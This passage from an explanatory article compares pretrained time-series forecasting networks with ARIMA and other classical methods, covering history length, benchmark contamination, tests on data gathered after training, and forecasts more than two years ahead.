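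Jerome and Simon also averaged each collection of up to 200 series into one. An average is smoother than its components, so the results may not apply to one product in one shop. On the averaged M3 monthly series, ARIMA had an error of 0.60 with only 49 training months, compared with 2.06 for the best network. Other choices put the classical methods at a disadvantage. ARIMA and exponential smoothing used at most the latest 200 observations and a season of at most 24 steps, although a daily season in ten-minute data has 144. Jerome and Simon also used the test results to pick the best of six networks and the best of four classical methods, which favours the networks because there were more of them to choose from.

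They also tried to improve the networks by training a small set of added weights on each dataset. With all the data, this reduced the error by a median of only 0.6%, and on short series it raised the error by as much as 52%. Fitting even a small part of a network to a short series brings back the estimation variance that pretraining avoids.

### Why the order reversed

Flexible methods trained from scratch on a single series were less accurate than formulas when the series was short and caught up as it grew. Pretrained networks, by contrast, tend to lead on short histories and lose that lead on long ones. Ebrahim and colleagues tested this on 1,000 monthly series from M4 by giving each method only the latest part of the history. The table gives the MASE for the following 18 months.

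| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history (median 281 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex, a pretrained network | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Average of ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |

With two years of data, the two networks were 5–6% more accurate than the average of three formulas, though Ebrahim and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. With four years of data, the difference disappeared.

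Estimation variance explains most of the reversal. A parametric model's constants, and even its form, depend on the 24 observations in the history, while a pretrained network fits none of its weights to them. On a long series, the network's error comes mainly from differences between that series and its training series, and more history only partly reduces this error. On the simulated seasonal ARIMA data, increasing the history from 24 to 200 observations reduced TimesFM-3's error from 1.32 to 1.16 and ARIMA's from 2.28 to 0.89.

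The formula overtakes the network only if one of its variants is close to the true rule. No variant was close for the simulated series with a sudden jump, and there longer histories slightly favoured TimesFM-3 over ARIMA. Beyond some length, more history can also stop helping a network. In one test in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), TimesFM's percentage error fell from 36% with 180 past values to 21% with 1,260, then rose to 22.5% with 2,460.

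On the full M4 histories, four entries from the 2018 competition, including Smyl's winning hybrid, were more accurate than every pretrained network that Ebrahim and colleagues tested. TimesFM-3 was level with the entries that placed fifth to seventh.

### Tests that may be in the training data

M4 has been public for years, so its test values may be in the training data of pretrained networks. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which Marcel Meyer and co-authors examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from all the models' training data. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduced a new benchmark, points out that contamination is harder to find in time series than in text, because a leaked series has no wording that a person could recognise.

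The networks' lead on public benchmarks can be large. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 tasks, Chen and Wang report a quantile loss (a measure of error across the whole range of forecasts) of 0.485 for Chronos-2 and 0.912 for automatic ARIMA, scaled so that repeating the last season's values scores 1. Contamination, where test data appear in a network's training data, need not explain this gap, because similar gaps occur on data that the networks cannot have seen. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports a quantile loss of 0.207 for TimesFM-3 and 0.547 for ARIMA on Wikipedia page views from 2026.

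Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured how much Chronos gains when it is tested on data it was trained on. Its training data include daily rainfall from one group of US gauges but not from neighbouring gauges in the same network. They compared its loss on 299 stretches of data from the first group with its loss on 300 stretches from the second, all from 2010 to 2014. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges in its training data. Five other networks that had apparently trained on neither group also did worse on those gauges, so rainfall there was probably harder to predict. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that training on these records could have lowered Chronos's loss by at most about 5–6%.

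They then planted copies of rainfall records in a new training set and continued training six networks on it. Most of the networks showed signs of memorising an exact copy after 8 to 80 exposures. By their estimate, each day of the rainfall records had appeared only about once in Chronos's original training. Only the TimesFM family clearly improved on a record after training on near-copies of it and on blends of it with other series, so related series in the training data are a greater concern for that family.

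These results cover one kind of data, and contamination had a clearer effect elsewhere. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that retrained Moirai without the benchmark's training data. The original model scored better than the retrained one on most of the affected datasets.

### Series observed after training

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested 13 forecasting methods on observations from January 2026 onwards. (They state that all the networks were released before then. TimesFM-3 was not, but its documented training data end in 2023.) Pretrained networks did best on five of the seven groups of series. The best network's error was 17–28% lower than the best formula's on Wikipedia page views and about 12% lower on weather and air quality. On Danish electricity data, the Theta formula came first, though its lead over the best networks was not significant. On exchange rates, no method differed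 significantly from any other.

The largest gains came on Wikipedia page views, which are also a large part of TimesFM's training data. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on page views, but only 0.09 places better on the other data. None of the networks had been trained on these observations, but TimesFM had learned how page views usually behave. This inductive bias is legitimate, but it means a shop whose sales are unlike anything in the training data should expect a smaller gain.

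Part of the gain comes from learning across many series, which does not require pretraining. On weekly page views, the best formula had a MASE of 1.50, an LSTM trained only on those series had 1.20, and TimesFM-3 had 1.07. Pretraining mattered more on daily page views, where the best formula had 0.93, the best network trained from scratch 0.87, and TimesFM-3 0.69. The pretrained networks were also overconfident, as their 80% forecast ranges contained fewer than 80% of the actual values. This matters to a shop that uses the upper end of the range to decide how much stock to hold.

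Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, using the previous 20 years as history. ARIMA, a parametric model, had the lowest average error, 0.540, compared with 0.607 for the pretrained network TimesFM-3, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few large misses raised the network's average. For example, it predicted that the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates would continue much further than they did.

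Neither study varied the length of the history, so the evidence that pretrained networks lead on very short series comes mainly from simulations and from M4, where contamination is possible. Live benchmarks may eventually fill this gap. *Impermanent* (Garza and Rosillo, 2026) scores forecasts of activity on 400 popular GitHub projects as new data arrive each day, so the test data are always newer than the forecasts.

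### Forecasts more than two years ahead

Ebrahim and colleagues also extended their simulations from 12 steps to 48, or four years of monthly data. In the last two years, ARIMA had a smaller worst-case ratio than TimesFM-3 (1.41 against 1.80), even when the S-curve process, on which the networks failed badly, was left out.

With 200 observations, the S-curve had already levelled off near a value of 200 when the forecast began, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the final step, Chronos-2's to 146 and TimesFM-2.5's to 98. Their errors over the 48 steps were 8.37, 5.30 and 12.22, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value. The study could not establish why the networks predicted a decline. Exponential smoothing can only extend a level, a slope and a season, which probably helped keep its error to 2.35.

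Networks do not always lose at long range. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* reports forecasts for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. One step ahead, all the methods were about equally accurate. At 252 steps, roughly a year of trading days, TiRex had an error of 8.3% and ARIMA had 9.7%. This is weak evidence, because a few large market moves can decide such a comparison.
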